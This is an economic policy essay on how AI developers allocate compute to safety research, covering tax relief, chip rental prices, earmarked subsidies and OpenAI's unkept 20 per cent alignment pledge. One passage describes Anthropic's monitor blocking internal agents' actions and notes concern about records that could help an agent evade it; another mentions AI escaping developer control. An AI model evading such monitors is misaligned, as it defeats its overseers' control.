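OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to alignment in 2023, but it has not published a safety share comparable to Anthropic's, and neither have Google, Meta or xAI. The AI labs at Google and Meta are part of much bigger companies that use chips for search, advertising and cloud services, so total spending on data centres is an even poorer guide to their research spending. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar figures regularly, although it concedes that developers have no standard method for calculating them. Without one, a company may report 15 per cent only because it counts the mixed work that Anthropic leaves out.

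### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A company that decides to do more safety research has to take the compute from another use. Gan takes the view of a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe with the least loss to customers, and asks which use the company should cut.

Customers lose service immediately when a firm moves compute from serving them to safety research. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers are affected later, because better models are delayed. But the delay also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, which reduces the risk further.

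Losing a given amount of compute slows capability research less when it starts with a larger share. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute used. If capability research has 50 per cent of the compute and loses five percentage points, it slows by about 5 per cent. If it starts with 70 per cent, the same loss slows it by only 3.6 per cent. In Gan's baseline, once capability research has more than about 64 per cent of the compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from other uses, even if customers could use all the compute that the research will eventually free.

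Gan points out that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers, which is above his threshold, but that figure includes free users, internal use and safety research. Removing free use, which is at most 7 per cent of the total, leaves 66 per cent. If 6 per cent of that is safety research, about 62 per cent remains, some of which is internal use. Anthropic is therefore too close to the threshold for its accounts to settle the question.

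A company that shifts compute to safety research loses revenue if it takes the compute from customers, and may lose its lead if it takes it from capability research. Much of the resulting reduction in risk benefits people who never pay the company.

### When profit alone pays for safety

Companies still have commercial reasons to do some safety research. The most straightforward reason, which Tsoy models, is that a safer AI model saves business customers money, so the company that supplies it can charge them more.

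The model has one AI provider and at least two businesses that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot makes each agency cheaper to run, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency pays for the mistake in lost reputation or penalties. The agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost per sale with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of data used for safety training, and b and β determine how costly mistakes are and how quickly training reduces them. Suppose a is 50 cents, b is $20 and β is 0.5 (assumed values). With 10,000 training examples, mistakes add 20 cents to the cost of each sale. With 40,000 examples they add 10 cents, and with 160,000 they add 5 cents. Halving the cost of mistakes takes four times as much data, so at some point more safety training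 costs more than it saves.

The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can then add their own safety training, which is more effective for them per example because their data fits their business better. Finally, the agencies compete for customers.

The provider may do too little safety training because it has to pay for the training before it bargains with the agencies over fees. Suppose extra training costs the provider $300,000 and saves each of five agencies $100,000, or $500,000 altogether. Once the provider has spent the money, the agencies have no reason to pay it back in full. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and split the savings, the provider collects an extra $250,000. It would lose $50,000 on training that is worth $200,000 more than it costs, so it doesn't do the training.

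Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. Suppose one of them spends $100,000 on safety training, saves $70,000 on mistakes and wins $50,000 of profit from its rivals because it is cheaper to run. It gains $20,000, while the agencies as a group lose $30,000. Every agency has the same incentive, so together they do more safety training than would maximise their combined profit. The extra training may still be worthwhile overall, because travellers get fewer bad answers.

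In Tsoy's model, regulation that enforces a minimum safety level on either the provider or the agencies raises investment in safety, but a very strict minimum can cut profits so much that the provider leaves the market. In an earlier model by other researchers, with one provider and one business customer, weak rules could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, which is a reason to be careful with policy advice from any single model of this kind.

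Audits, fines and subsidies could all get the provider in the example to do the extra training. A subsidy of just over $50,000 would be enough, as would the prospect of a fine of the same size for not doing it. An audit that requires the training would leave the provider $50,000 worse off. Most of the benefit of a subsidy would go to the five travel agencies, which could have paid for the training themselves by agreeing in advance to share the cost. Nobody would then need to step in. So public money is hard to justify for this kind of safety work, unless bargaining is impractical because there are thousands of customers.

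Some of the model's assumptions favour safety. It assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, because the cost a already includes the best balance between safety and usefulness. It also assumes a single provider, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for many of the same customers. This competition probably weakens each company's bargaining position, so it keeps less of what its safety work saves, though a reputation for reliability could also win it business.

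### Harm that no customer pays to prevent

The travel agency pays for safety because the mistakes cost it money. If someone uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, the victims lose money and the user gains. No customer pays extra for a model that refuses this request, and the fraudster may switch to a competitor. Tsoy's model includes this kind of harm only if a regulator turns it into a cost for the business.

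A safety measure can even reduce sales to honest customers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter on biology questions blocks 1,000 dangerous requests a month, along with 50,000 harmless ones from students and drug researchers. The company hears complaints about the 50,000 and earns nothing from stopping the 1,000, so someone who looked only at revenue would loosen the filter.

Companies sometimes accept such costs. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record by citing, among other things, its very strict biology filters, the delayed release of its Mythos model and its clash with the Department of Defense. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot, but thinks that in several cases it had to make them for other legitimate reasons. The critic Amodei was replying to had pointed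 to decisions that included deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some room to act on more than profit. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. In the example with five uses of compute, directors who gave some weight to the $16 an hour that outsiders gain could approve the search for hidden behaviour without breaching their duty. But the law doesn't specify how much weight to give that gain, and investors will watch the compute bill more closely once they can trade the shares.

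### The gap between firms and universities

Companies have far more compute than universities, so they alone can investigate some questions. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 would pay for about 690,000 chips running nonstop, roughly 500 times the number of H100-generation chips in NAIRR's federally supported machines. The comparison is loose because Anthropic uses several types of chip and may pay less than $3, which would make the gap wider. Even the estimated 6 per cent for safety would pay for about 27,000 chips, 20 times as many as NAIRR has.

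Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies, cloud customers and governments used the rest. Universities are short of compute mainly because they can't pay for it, and a public funder with enough money could still find chips to rent. Finding them may become harder, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

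This gap may narrow what the field studies. A handful of companies decide which experiments run at the largest scale, and they all weigh those experiments against similar alternative uses of the compute. Research that is scientifically interesting but unlikely to improve a product or protect the company's reputation has to be worth more than a shadow price several times the market price of compute. University researchers can do such research, but only on smaller models or on the companies' models without internal access. The companies' preferences also spread through the credits they give out, although the link between credits and less use of open models was statistically fragile.

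The argument that company spending has narrowed the research agenda is plausible, but most of the evidence for it only shows who has the compute. Proving it would require knowing what researchers would have studied if universities had owned the chips. Safety's low share of research is not peculiar to companies. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up only 2 per cent of AI research papers worldwide, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024. Among papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, the share was 5 per cent. Academics wrote many of these papers and, although they had no customers to serve, still worked mostly on other things. However, a share of papers isn't comparable with a share of compute, and the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

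Companies have also produced safety research that others can use. The Georgetown study found that American universities and companies contributed the most to the subject, although OpenAI was not a major contributor of papers. Anthropic published its experiment with nine agents, which a university group could afford to repeat because its $18,000 cost is less than many research grants. Companies that release model weights, such as the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, have given outside researchers strong recent models whose internals they can study. No public programme has matched these models; BLOOM and Apertus are more open but weaker.

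Some safety work has no public counterpart because it depends on running AI at a scale that only companies reach. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people. A university with a dozen agents would take years to see as many real failures. Anthropic needs this monitoring to run its own business safely, so it would probably pay for it without a subsidy.

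Outsiders lack the records of the agents' behaviour that the monitoring produces. Researchers need these records to find out whether the monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage, and more GPU-hours are no substitute. Publishing a sample would take Anthropic little compute, though someone would first have to remove customers' data and anything that would help an agent or an attacker evade the monitor.

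## Tax relief, cloud credits and the market price of compute

Companies that buy their own compute also receive public support for it, mostly through the tax system. The US federal government lets them deduct the cost of chips immediately, most states charge no sales tax on data-centre equipment, and a federal research credit covers some rented compute. Unlike with NAIRR, nobody reviews how the companies plan to use the chips.

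### Deducting the cost of chips at once

A company can deduct the cost of its equipment from its taxable profit, normally over several years as the equipment loses value (depreciation). The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US tax law of July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost in the first year. MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025) shows that the law permanently raised this first-year share from 40 to 100 per cent and left the corporate tax rate at 21 per cent. Servers, networking and cooling equipment qualify, according to Quartz. Compute Law Blog explains that the deduction has no upper limit and applies to equipment acquired after 19 January 2025.

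The company deducts the same total either way, so it gains only from the timing. Suppose it buys $100 of chips and would otherwise deduct $20 at the end of each of the next five years. Each deduction saves $4.20 in tax. If the company discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, the five savings are worth

4.20/1.08 + 4.20/1.08² + 4.20/1.08³ + 4.20/1.08⁴ + 4.20/1.08⁵ = $16.77

Deducting the full cost of $100 of chips immediately saves $21 in tax today. That is worth $4.23 more than spreading the deduction over several years, or about 4 per cent of the price of the chips. The gain over the previous law, which already let buyers deduct 40 per cent immediately, is only about $2.50.

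At a discount rate of 12 per cent the write-off would be worth $5.86, so a start-up that pays a lot for its capital should gain more than Microsoft does. But many start-ups have no profit to deduct it from. They can carry the deduction forward as a loss, but then they lose the advantage of having it early.

The sums in the news are much larger because they include all the tax a company avoids in one year. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, estimates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase together received $83 billion in federal income tax breaks in 2025 (Groz, 2026). Depreciation accounted for close to $12 billion of Microsoft's share and $6.5 billion of Amazon's.

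Much of that is tax the companies will pay later. In the example, the write-off cuts the first year's tax by $16.80 more than the five-year schedule would, but only about a quarter of this is a lasting gain. A quarter of what Microsoft and Amazon saved would be about $4.7 billion, though some of that comes from equipment unrelated to AI. This is still several times the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security in 2026.

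Part of the tax relief can't have changed what companies bought, because it covered spending they had made before the law passed. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that companies would claim $16 billion in new tax breaks on this earlier spending, according to Common Dreams.

### State sales taxes

If sales tax is 6 per cent, an exemption saves a company $6 on $100 of chips. A profitable company could have deducted that tax, so its real saving is about $4.70, slightly more than it gains from the federal write-off. The exemption also helps a company that makes no profit.

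Virginia's exemption shows how quickly the cost can grow. State lawmakers approved it in 2010, and early estimates put the cost at about $2.1 million a year. The Commonwealth Institute estimates the cost at $1.9 billion for the 2025 budget year. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives a figure of $1.6 billion for the latest year, perhaps because it leaves out local taxes. Texas expects to lose at least $3.1 billion over two years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Texas Is Giving Data Centers More Than $1 Billion in Tax Breaks* (2026).

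A national total is hard to calculate because at least 14 states don't disclose how much tax revenue they lose, according to a report by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies (cited in Fortune, 2026). Illinois stopped publishing an annual figure in its 2023 financial year, while the number of projects there with the exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024.

States get some of the money back through other taxes. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites an estimate by Virginia's legislative auditors that the state recovered about 48 cents of each dollar of lost revenue. Virginia considered ending the exemption in 2026 but kept it. If it had ended the exemption, some data centres would probably have gone to Texas or another state with one, so the national supply of compute would have changed little. The exemptions across most states affect the price of compute more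 than any single state's exemption does.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) denies that these exemptions are subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment. That practice makes sense because a tax on equipment becomes part of the price of the final product, which the state then taxes again. An exemption for all machinery gives chips no advantage over other machinery, but one limited to servers in large data centres favours Amazon over a start-up with a single rack, which still has to pay the tax.

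### Research credits for rented compute

The write-off goes to whoever owns the chips. A company that rents them can instead claim the US research credit, which covers payments for the use of someone else's computers in research. Computing used to serve customers doesn't qualify, so the credit favours research over sales. It applies to capability and safety research on the same terms.

Under the simpler of the two methods for calculating the credit, a company gets 14 per cent of its qualifying spending above a threshold, which is half its average annual qualifying spending over the previous three years. A company that averaged $100 million has a threshold of $50 million, so if it now spends $150 million, it gets 14 per cent of the $100 million above the threshold, or $14 million.

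An extra dollar of research compute is worth less than 14 cents to the company, because it raises the average used to calculate the credit in each of the next three years, which cuts each of those credits by 2.3 cents. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the extra dollar is worth about 8 cents, and a rule against claiming both the credit and the full deduction reduces this to just over 6 cents.

Groz reports that Meta received $12.6 billion in tax relief for research and development in 2025. That is 22 per cent of its research and development spending, too much to come from the credit alone. The figure probably includes the effect of another change in the July 2025 law, which lets companies deduct domestic research costs at once instead of over five years. These costs include salaries as well as compute.

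### OpenAI's request for more

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and parts for the electricity grid. Such a credit would be worth $35 on $100 of servers, about eight times as much as the write-off.

The following month its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for the financing of AI infrastructure. She soon said instead, more generally, that government should play its part, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). A guarantee is a subsidy even if the government never pays out. If a company would pay 9 per cent interest on a $10 billion loan, but 6 per cent if taxpayers promised to cover a default, the guarantee would save it $300 million a year and shift the risk to taxpayers.

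Brookings compares this to the nineteenth-century American railways. The government gave railway companies land and cheap loans, but left them free to overcharge farmers served by only one line. Congress began to regulate them in 1887, after decades of complaints. Brookings therefore wants any public support for AI infrastructure to require open access on fair terms. This condition would help universities and smaller companies get compute, but it wouldn't lead anyone to use more of it for safety research.

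### Who gains when chips are scarce

When factories can't make many more chips, a subsidy for buyers mostly raises the price. A short formula shows by how much.

Suppose buyers who account for a share f of demand get a subsidy of τ per cent, and the market price then rises by p per cent. Sellers supply εS·p per cent more, where εS is the elasticity of supply. The price that buyers pay changes by p − τ for those with the subsidy and by p for everyone else, which averages p − f·τ. Demand therefore changes by −εD·(p − f·τ), where εD is the size of the elasticity of demand. Supply and demand have to change by the same amount, so

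p = f·τ·εD/(εS + εD)

With assumed values of f = 0.9, τ = 10 per cent, εD = 1 and εS = 0.2, the market price rises by 7.5 per cent. Supported firms pay 2.5 per cent less than before, while everyone else pays the full increase. Only the elasticity of supply varies in the table.

| Elasticity of supply | Market price, paid by everyone else | Price after subsidy for supported firms | Total compute sold |
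|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9% | −1% | No change |
| 0.2 | +7.5% | −2.5% | +1.5% |
| 1 | +4.5% | −5.5% | +4.5% |
| 5 | +1.5% | −8.5% | +7.5% |

At an elasticity of 0.2, for every $9 the government spends, sellers gain $7.50 and supported firms gain $2.25, while everyone else loses 75 cents. A 10 per cent subsidy is close to what a profitable American company receives, since the write-off and the sales tax exemption are together worth about $9 on $100 of chips. But the formula assumes that no seller can set the price, and Nvidia designs about 80 per cent of AI chips, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*.

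"Everyone else" includes universities and non-profits that buy their own chips, start-ups without profits, and buyers in other countries, such as EuroHPC. Many of the universities and non-profits already pay no sales tax, but they have no taxable profit from which to deduct the cost of the chips. Those who rent compute are better protected, because a cloud company that gets the relief may pass some of it on.

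A change of this size could slightly shift the mix of research. Suppose supported firms use 90 units of compute and devote 6 per cent to safety, while everyone else uses 10 units and devotes 20 per cent. Safety research then gets 7.4 units. After the subsidy, supported firms use 92.25 units and everyone else uses 9.25. Total compute has grown by 1.5 units, but safety research gets slightly less, at about 7.39 units.

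Adding capacity lowers the price for outsiders instead of raising it. If a government helped factories make 1.8 per cent more chips at any given price, the same elasticities imply that the price would fall by 1.5 per cent for everybody, including the university. Total use would rise by 1.5 per cent, as it did under the subsidy.

To add capacity in this sense, a government has to relieve whatever limits supply. Buying chips for a public supercomputer doesn't do that, because the government competes with other buyers for what the factories already make. In 2026 the limit was often memory chips, but it could become electricity or buildings. If chips sat in warehouses waiting for power, the support for data centres and the grid that OpenAI requested would add usable compute.

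### Rents and shortages in 2026

The cost of renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its newest generation in wide use, doubled between February and May 2026, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. The rental price of the older H100 rose by 63 per cent in a single month. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that from January to October, rental prices rose by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35 per cent for the H100, based on an investor's analysis of data from the price tracker Ornn. Part of the H100's one-month rise had apparently reversed by October.

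Tax relief can explain only a small part of the rise in rents. In the example with scarce chips, a 10 per cent subsidy raised the price by 7.5 per cent, but actual rents rose by many times that. Demand for AI grew faster than the supply of memory chips. The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that memory may stay tight through 2027. It adds that large technology companies can secure supplies through long-term contracts, while small buyers may pay more.

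Small buyers were already paying more. The same newspaper reports that the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, cost about $8,565 at its release in March 2025 and $16,000 in Nvidia's US store by the time of the report. A lab with $50,000 could buy five at the first price and three at the second.

By late 2026 the shortage seemed to be easing in parts of the market. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its rental price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It was also offering H200s for early 2027 at around $5, when Ornn's price was $6.53. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, an executive at one AI service provider said that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent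 wanted to buy.

Some AI developers had rented more servers than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said start-ups were quietly trying to rent out the excess. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relays that one of these start-ups was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business.

Other data suggest that compute is still scarce. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that Ornn's hourly price for a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, despite a small fall in November. These figures come mostly from smaller cloud companies and are weak evidence of what Amazon or Microsoft charge. Rents also vary with contract length and cluster size, so SpaceX's price can fall while an index rises. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips in December,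 with separate prices for rentals that the supplier can interrupt, because buyers find offers hard to compare.

At the December rents, a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months, according to 中财网. Few companies would need a 4 per cent tax saving to buy chips on those terms. The relief matters more if rents fall, because a small saving can then determine whether another data centre is worth building. Idle chips also make supply more elastic, so more of a subsidy reaches buyers.

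The $3 an hour assumed in earlier examples is now low for newer chips. At $6.53 an hour, the university lab with $30,000 can rent an H200 for about 4,600 hours instead of 10,000. A fixed cash grant buys fewer hours when rental prices rise, but an allocation of free hours on a public machine stays the same. If a voucher pays half the price, the government and the user split the increase until the voucher runs out.

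Falling rents give funders an opportunity to lease GPUs for research. SpaceX was looking for a tenant for a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. If it were willing to divide the cluster, 500 of them would cost about $22 million for a year at $5 per GPU-hour. That would be a heavy expense for NSF, whose award for running NAIRR is $7 million a year, but a manageable one for Coefficient Giving.

### What relief without a purpose pays for

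A company gets the same deduction whether it uses a chip to train a stronger model, place advertisements or search a model for signs of deception. Like any general discount, tax relief therefore doesn't change how the company ranks its projects. Safety projects that rank low benefit only once the company has bought enough compute for the projects above them.

Unconditional tax relief spares the tax authority from judging research, which it would probably do badly, but it is an expensive way to fund safety. If a company put 6 per cent of its additional compute into safety, the government would have to pay for nearly 17 GPU-hours to add one GPU-hour of safety research, even if the company would have bought none of them without the relief.

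Taxes also affect the choice between machines and people. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25 per cent in the 2010s, and equipment and software at about 10 per cent. An effective rate combines all the taxes and deductions that apply to an activity. The rate on equipment and software fell to about 5 per cent after a 2017 tax cut introduced a temporary full write-off. The 2025 law made the write-off permanent.

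When taxes favour machines, a company may automate a task even if the machine is no better than the worker. Suppose a worker and a machine each cost $100 to do a job before tax, and taxes add $25 to the worker's cost and $5 to the machine's. The company saves $20 by using the machine, but the economy produces nothing extra. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best one in their model would raise employment by about 4 per cent. This figure depends on the model, which they fitted to the American economy before today's language models arrived.

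Their paper is about companies that use automation, but those companies are the AI developers' customers. If taxes make it more attractive to replace staff with software, demand rises for AI systems that can do whole jobs, which gives developers more reason to build them. The size of this effect on AI research is unknown.

Within a research team, the tax bias toward compute over staff is smaller than one would expect from the tax rates. Between 2022 and 2024, American companies had to deduct research salaries over five years but could deduct much of the cost of new chips immediately. The 2025 law removed that difference for domestic research. Wages are still taxed, so compute keeps some advantage over people, which disadvantages safety work that depends mostly on researchers' time.

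### Credits and investments from suppliers

Suppliers of compute, unlike tax authorities, often limit their support to particular products. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free time on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. In 2024, Amazon announced Build on Trainium, a $110 million programme that offers university researchers credits for Trainium, the company's own chip. Amazon also benefits, because few researchers know how to program a new chip, and those in the programme write software that later customers can use.

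Using free hours on an unfamiliar chip also takes up researchers' time. Suppose a team receives $50,000 of credits but spends two months of an engineer's time, worth $25,000, adapting its programs. The credits are then worth at most $25,000 to the team. Once the team has adapted its programs, it has a reason to stay with that supplier.

Suppliers also invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money on their investors' compute. By early 2025, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google had invested about $3 billion in it. A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission examined both partnerships and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. It found that such deals require the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

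Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for shares in a developer, and the developer must spend $800 million of it on the cloud company's compute. If that compute costs $500 million to provide, the cloud company gives up only $700 million in cash for its shares. This makes the deal attractive when the company has idle chips. When chips are scarce, it could have sold the same compute to someone else for $800 million, so the shares effectively cost it the full $1 billion.

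When a compute supplier buys shares in an AI developer and also sells it compute, the deal is a compute subsidy only if the supplier overpays for the shares or sells the compute below the market price. Otherwise the developer has paid for everything it received, partly in shares. The deal can still affect research, because a developer that couldn't have raised the money elsewhere can now train a larger model, on chips that the investor chose to offer.

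Anthropic has avoided depending on one supplier by using Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips. Sen reports that it has also committed up to $120.5 billion for compute from SpaceX through 2029. A developer of that size can afford separate engineers for each type of chip, but a university group usually can't. A donation worth far less than Amazon's investment in Anthropic may therefore influence the group's methods more than that investment influences Anthropic's.

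Nvidia supports its customers with guarantees. 中财网 puts Nvidia's commitments on behalf of cloud companies at up to $118 billion. If a lender charges a cloud company less because Nvidia has promised to cover losses, the company can buy more chips, as it could with the federal guarantee that Friar suggested. With Nvidia's guarantees, however, its shareholders bear the risk instead of taxpayers, and the help goes only to buyers of its chips.

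### How chips shape research methods

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure and be neglected for years. Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue, because these chips do a few operations very fast and may be slow at everything else.

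GPUs are the best-known example. Their makers designed them for graphics, which requires many simple calculations at once, and neural networks happen to need the same thing. Neural networks were decades old when AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on GPUs, won a major competition in 2012. Researchers then moved to neural networks in large numbers.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chip makers may optimise their products for transformers and leave text diffusion without efficient hardware. A standard language model writes one token after another, while a text diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and improves the whole passage over several steps. The prediction may exaggerate the contrast between transformers and text diffusion, because many text diffusion models contain transformers and can use much of the same hardware.

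The same problem could affect safety research. Suppose a sparse network, which has very few connections, is easier to understand than a standard network that performs equally well. Training the sparse network takes 3,000 hours on an ordinary GPU, which wastes time on the missing connections, while training the standard one takes 1,000 (hypothetical figures). At $6 an hour, the safety tax, or extra cost of the sparse network, is $12,000. A 50 per cent discount cuts this to $6,000, but the sparse network still costs three times as much as the standard one. Training it might take only 900 hours on a chip that skipped the missing connections, but a team whose credits work only on ordinary GPUs would not find this out.

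Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop methods for new kinds of chips, including those designed for networks with few connections, before the chips are widely available. Working software gives a chip maker evidence that customers will exist. A funder could help by paying for the programming and letting the team choose its chips. Governments can instead steer that choice, as China does by subsidising electricity only for data centres with Chinese chips.

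## Earmarking compute for safety research inside firms

A funder can give a firm compute, or a discount on it, for safety research only, whereas tax relief leaves the firm free to decide how it uses its chips. How much safety research the earmark adds depends on what the firm then does with its own compute.

### Why an earmark may change little

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute and always uses 6 per cent of its total for safety research. A funder gives it 4 more units for safety only. The firm now has 104 units, and 6 per cent of that is 6.24. It uses the 4 donated units for safety, adds 2.24 of its own, and moves its other 3.76 safety units to other work. The firm has kept to the terms of the gift, but safety research has gained only 0.24 units.

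A gift of 10 units works better because it is more than the 6 units the firm wants to use for safety. The firm withdraws all 6 of its own units, but the 10 donated units have to stay in safety research, which gains 4 units. A price cut works better still if the firm's spending on safety compute is fixed, because at half price the same money buys 12 units instead of 6.

| Support | Safety compute | All other compute | Cost to the funder | Cost per added unit of safety |
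|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 94 | 0 | |
| Gift of 4 units | 6.24 | 97.76 | 4 | 16.7 |
| Gift of 10 units | 10 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Half price for safety compute | 12 | 94 | 6 | 1 |

With an earmarked gift of up to about 6.4 units, the firm does what it would have done with an unrestricted gift. Each donated unit beyond that adds a full unit of safety research. A small earmarked gift of 4 units is therefore the worst choice in the table when the firm already does some safety work, but it would add 4 units of safety research at a firm that does none.

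The effect of the price cut depends on what we assume about the firm's spending. If the firm wants exactly 6 units of safety compute whatever the price, it buys 6, saves half the cost, and adds no safety compute. The discount also does little while chips are scarce. In the earlier example of a firm with a fixed number of GPU-hours, the search for hidden behaviour was worth $4 an hour to the firm and other work was worth $10. Half off a $3 hour makes the search $1.50 more attractive, which doesn't close the $6 gap. A gift of chips would at least give the firm more GPU-hours.

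A funder could try to stop a firm from replacing its own safety compute with subsidised compute by paying only for safety compute above last year's amount. This condition is weak if the firm is growing fast. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. At that rate, a firm with 100 units of compute has 400 a year later. If it uses 6 per cent for safety in both years, its safety compute rises from 6 units to 24, and the funder pays for 18 units that the firm would have used anyway. Paying only for safety compute above last year's share of total compute avoids this problem.

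### Safety-only subsidies, certificates and penalties

In their 2023 race model, Jensen and colleagues describe subsidised compute as a moral hazard problem, because the funder may know everything about a developer and still not control what it does with the chips. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen summarises later work with Trager and Emery-Xu on three ways round this. A third party, such as a government, could:

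- subsidise only the inputs to safety research
- subsidise all of a developer's spending, but only if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a set level of safety
- penalise developers that fall short of that level, without any subsidy.

They find that safety-only subsidies, certified subsidies and penalties all promote safety better than a subsidy developers can spend as they like. Certified subsidies and penalties can be much more cost-effective than safety-only subsidies and produce much more safety.

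The 2023 model's equations show how this ranking can arise. The table gives their solutions for the two identical developers from the earlier example, with θ at 1.5, α and β at 0.5, and a disaster cost of half the prize. These values are assumed, and the results are not from the later paper.

| Policy | Each developer's safety odds | Chance of no disaster | Cost to the funder, as a share of the prize |
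|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 82.6% | 0 |
| Half price on all compute | 9.3 | 81.5% | 16% |
| Half price on safety compute | 11.7 | 84.9% | 7% |
| 73 per cent off safety compute | 13.7 | 86.8% | 16% |
| Half price on all compute for developers that reach odds of 20 | 20 | 90.7% | 16% |
| Penalty of 3 per cent of the prize for odds below 20 | 20 | 90.7% | 0 |

The safety-only discount is less effective because developers respond by competing harder on performance. When safety compute is half price, each developer buys 78 per cent more of it but also 19 per cent more performance compute, since improving performance now carries less risk. The certificate prevents this by requiring a developer that raises its performance to raise its safety spending too, or lose the discount on all its compute.

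The penalty costs the funder nothing because both developers avoid it. Each developer's expected payoff also rises, from 24 per cent of the prize with no policy to 32 per cent. Jensen explains in the summary that each developer would like everyone to be careful but would be at a disadvantage if it were the only one, so it may welcome a penalty that also binds its rivals. In this example, they avoid the penalty partly by cutting performance compute by almost half. The model leaves out the loss to people waiting for better products. Han and colleagues found that penalties can do more harm than good when the risk is low.

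With a safety-only subsidy, someone has to check that the firm uses the subsidised compute for safety research and hasn't withdrawn its own compute from that research. The subsidy suits cases where safety work is easy to recognise but its results are hard to measure. Certification suits the reverse case, because the auditor has to judge how safe the finished system will be but doesn't need to know how the firm used each GPU-hour.

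Jensen stresses that the auditor must judge how safe development will be once the subsidy is in place. A developer that is careful today might use subsidised compute to race ahead, and a rival that received nothing might cut corners to keep up. The certificate therefore depends on a forecast, which makes the auditor's job harder. Anyone can check whether a spam filter meets a standard such as blocking 90 per cent of attacks. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a future AI system will escape its developer's control, so the kind of certificate described in the model isn't yet possible for the risks that matter most in it.

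AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends that American developers get tax credits for safety research and an advantage in government purchasing for systems verified as safe. The tax credit would subsidize only safety research, and the tax authority would decide what counts. The purchasing advantage would work more like a certificate. It would reward only a finished product that an inspector can test, so it couldn't do much about dangers that arise before a model goes on sale.

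### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

Requiring a firm to devote a set share of its compute to safety avoids the offset in the first example, since the firm can't meet the requirement by withdrawing its own units. OpenAI set itself a target of this kind in 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. It assigned the work to a new group called the Superalignment team.

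Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though the team's compute never came close to 20 per cent. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the pledge, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

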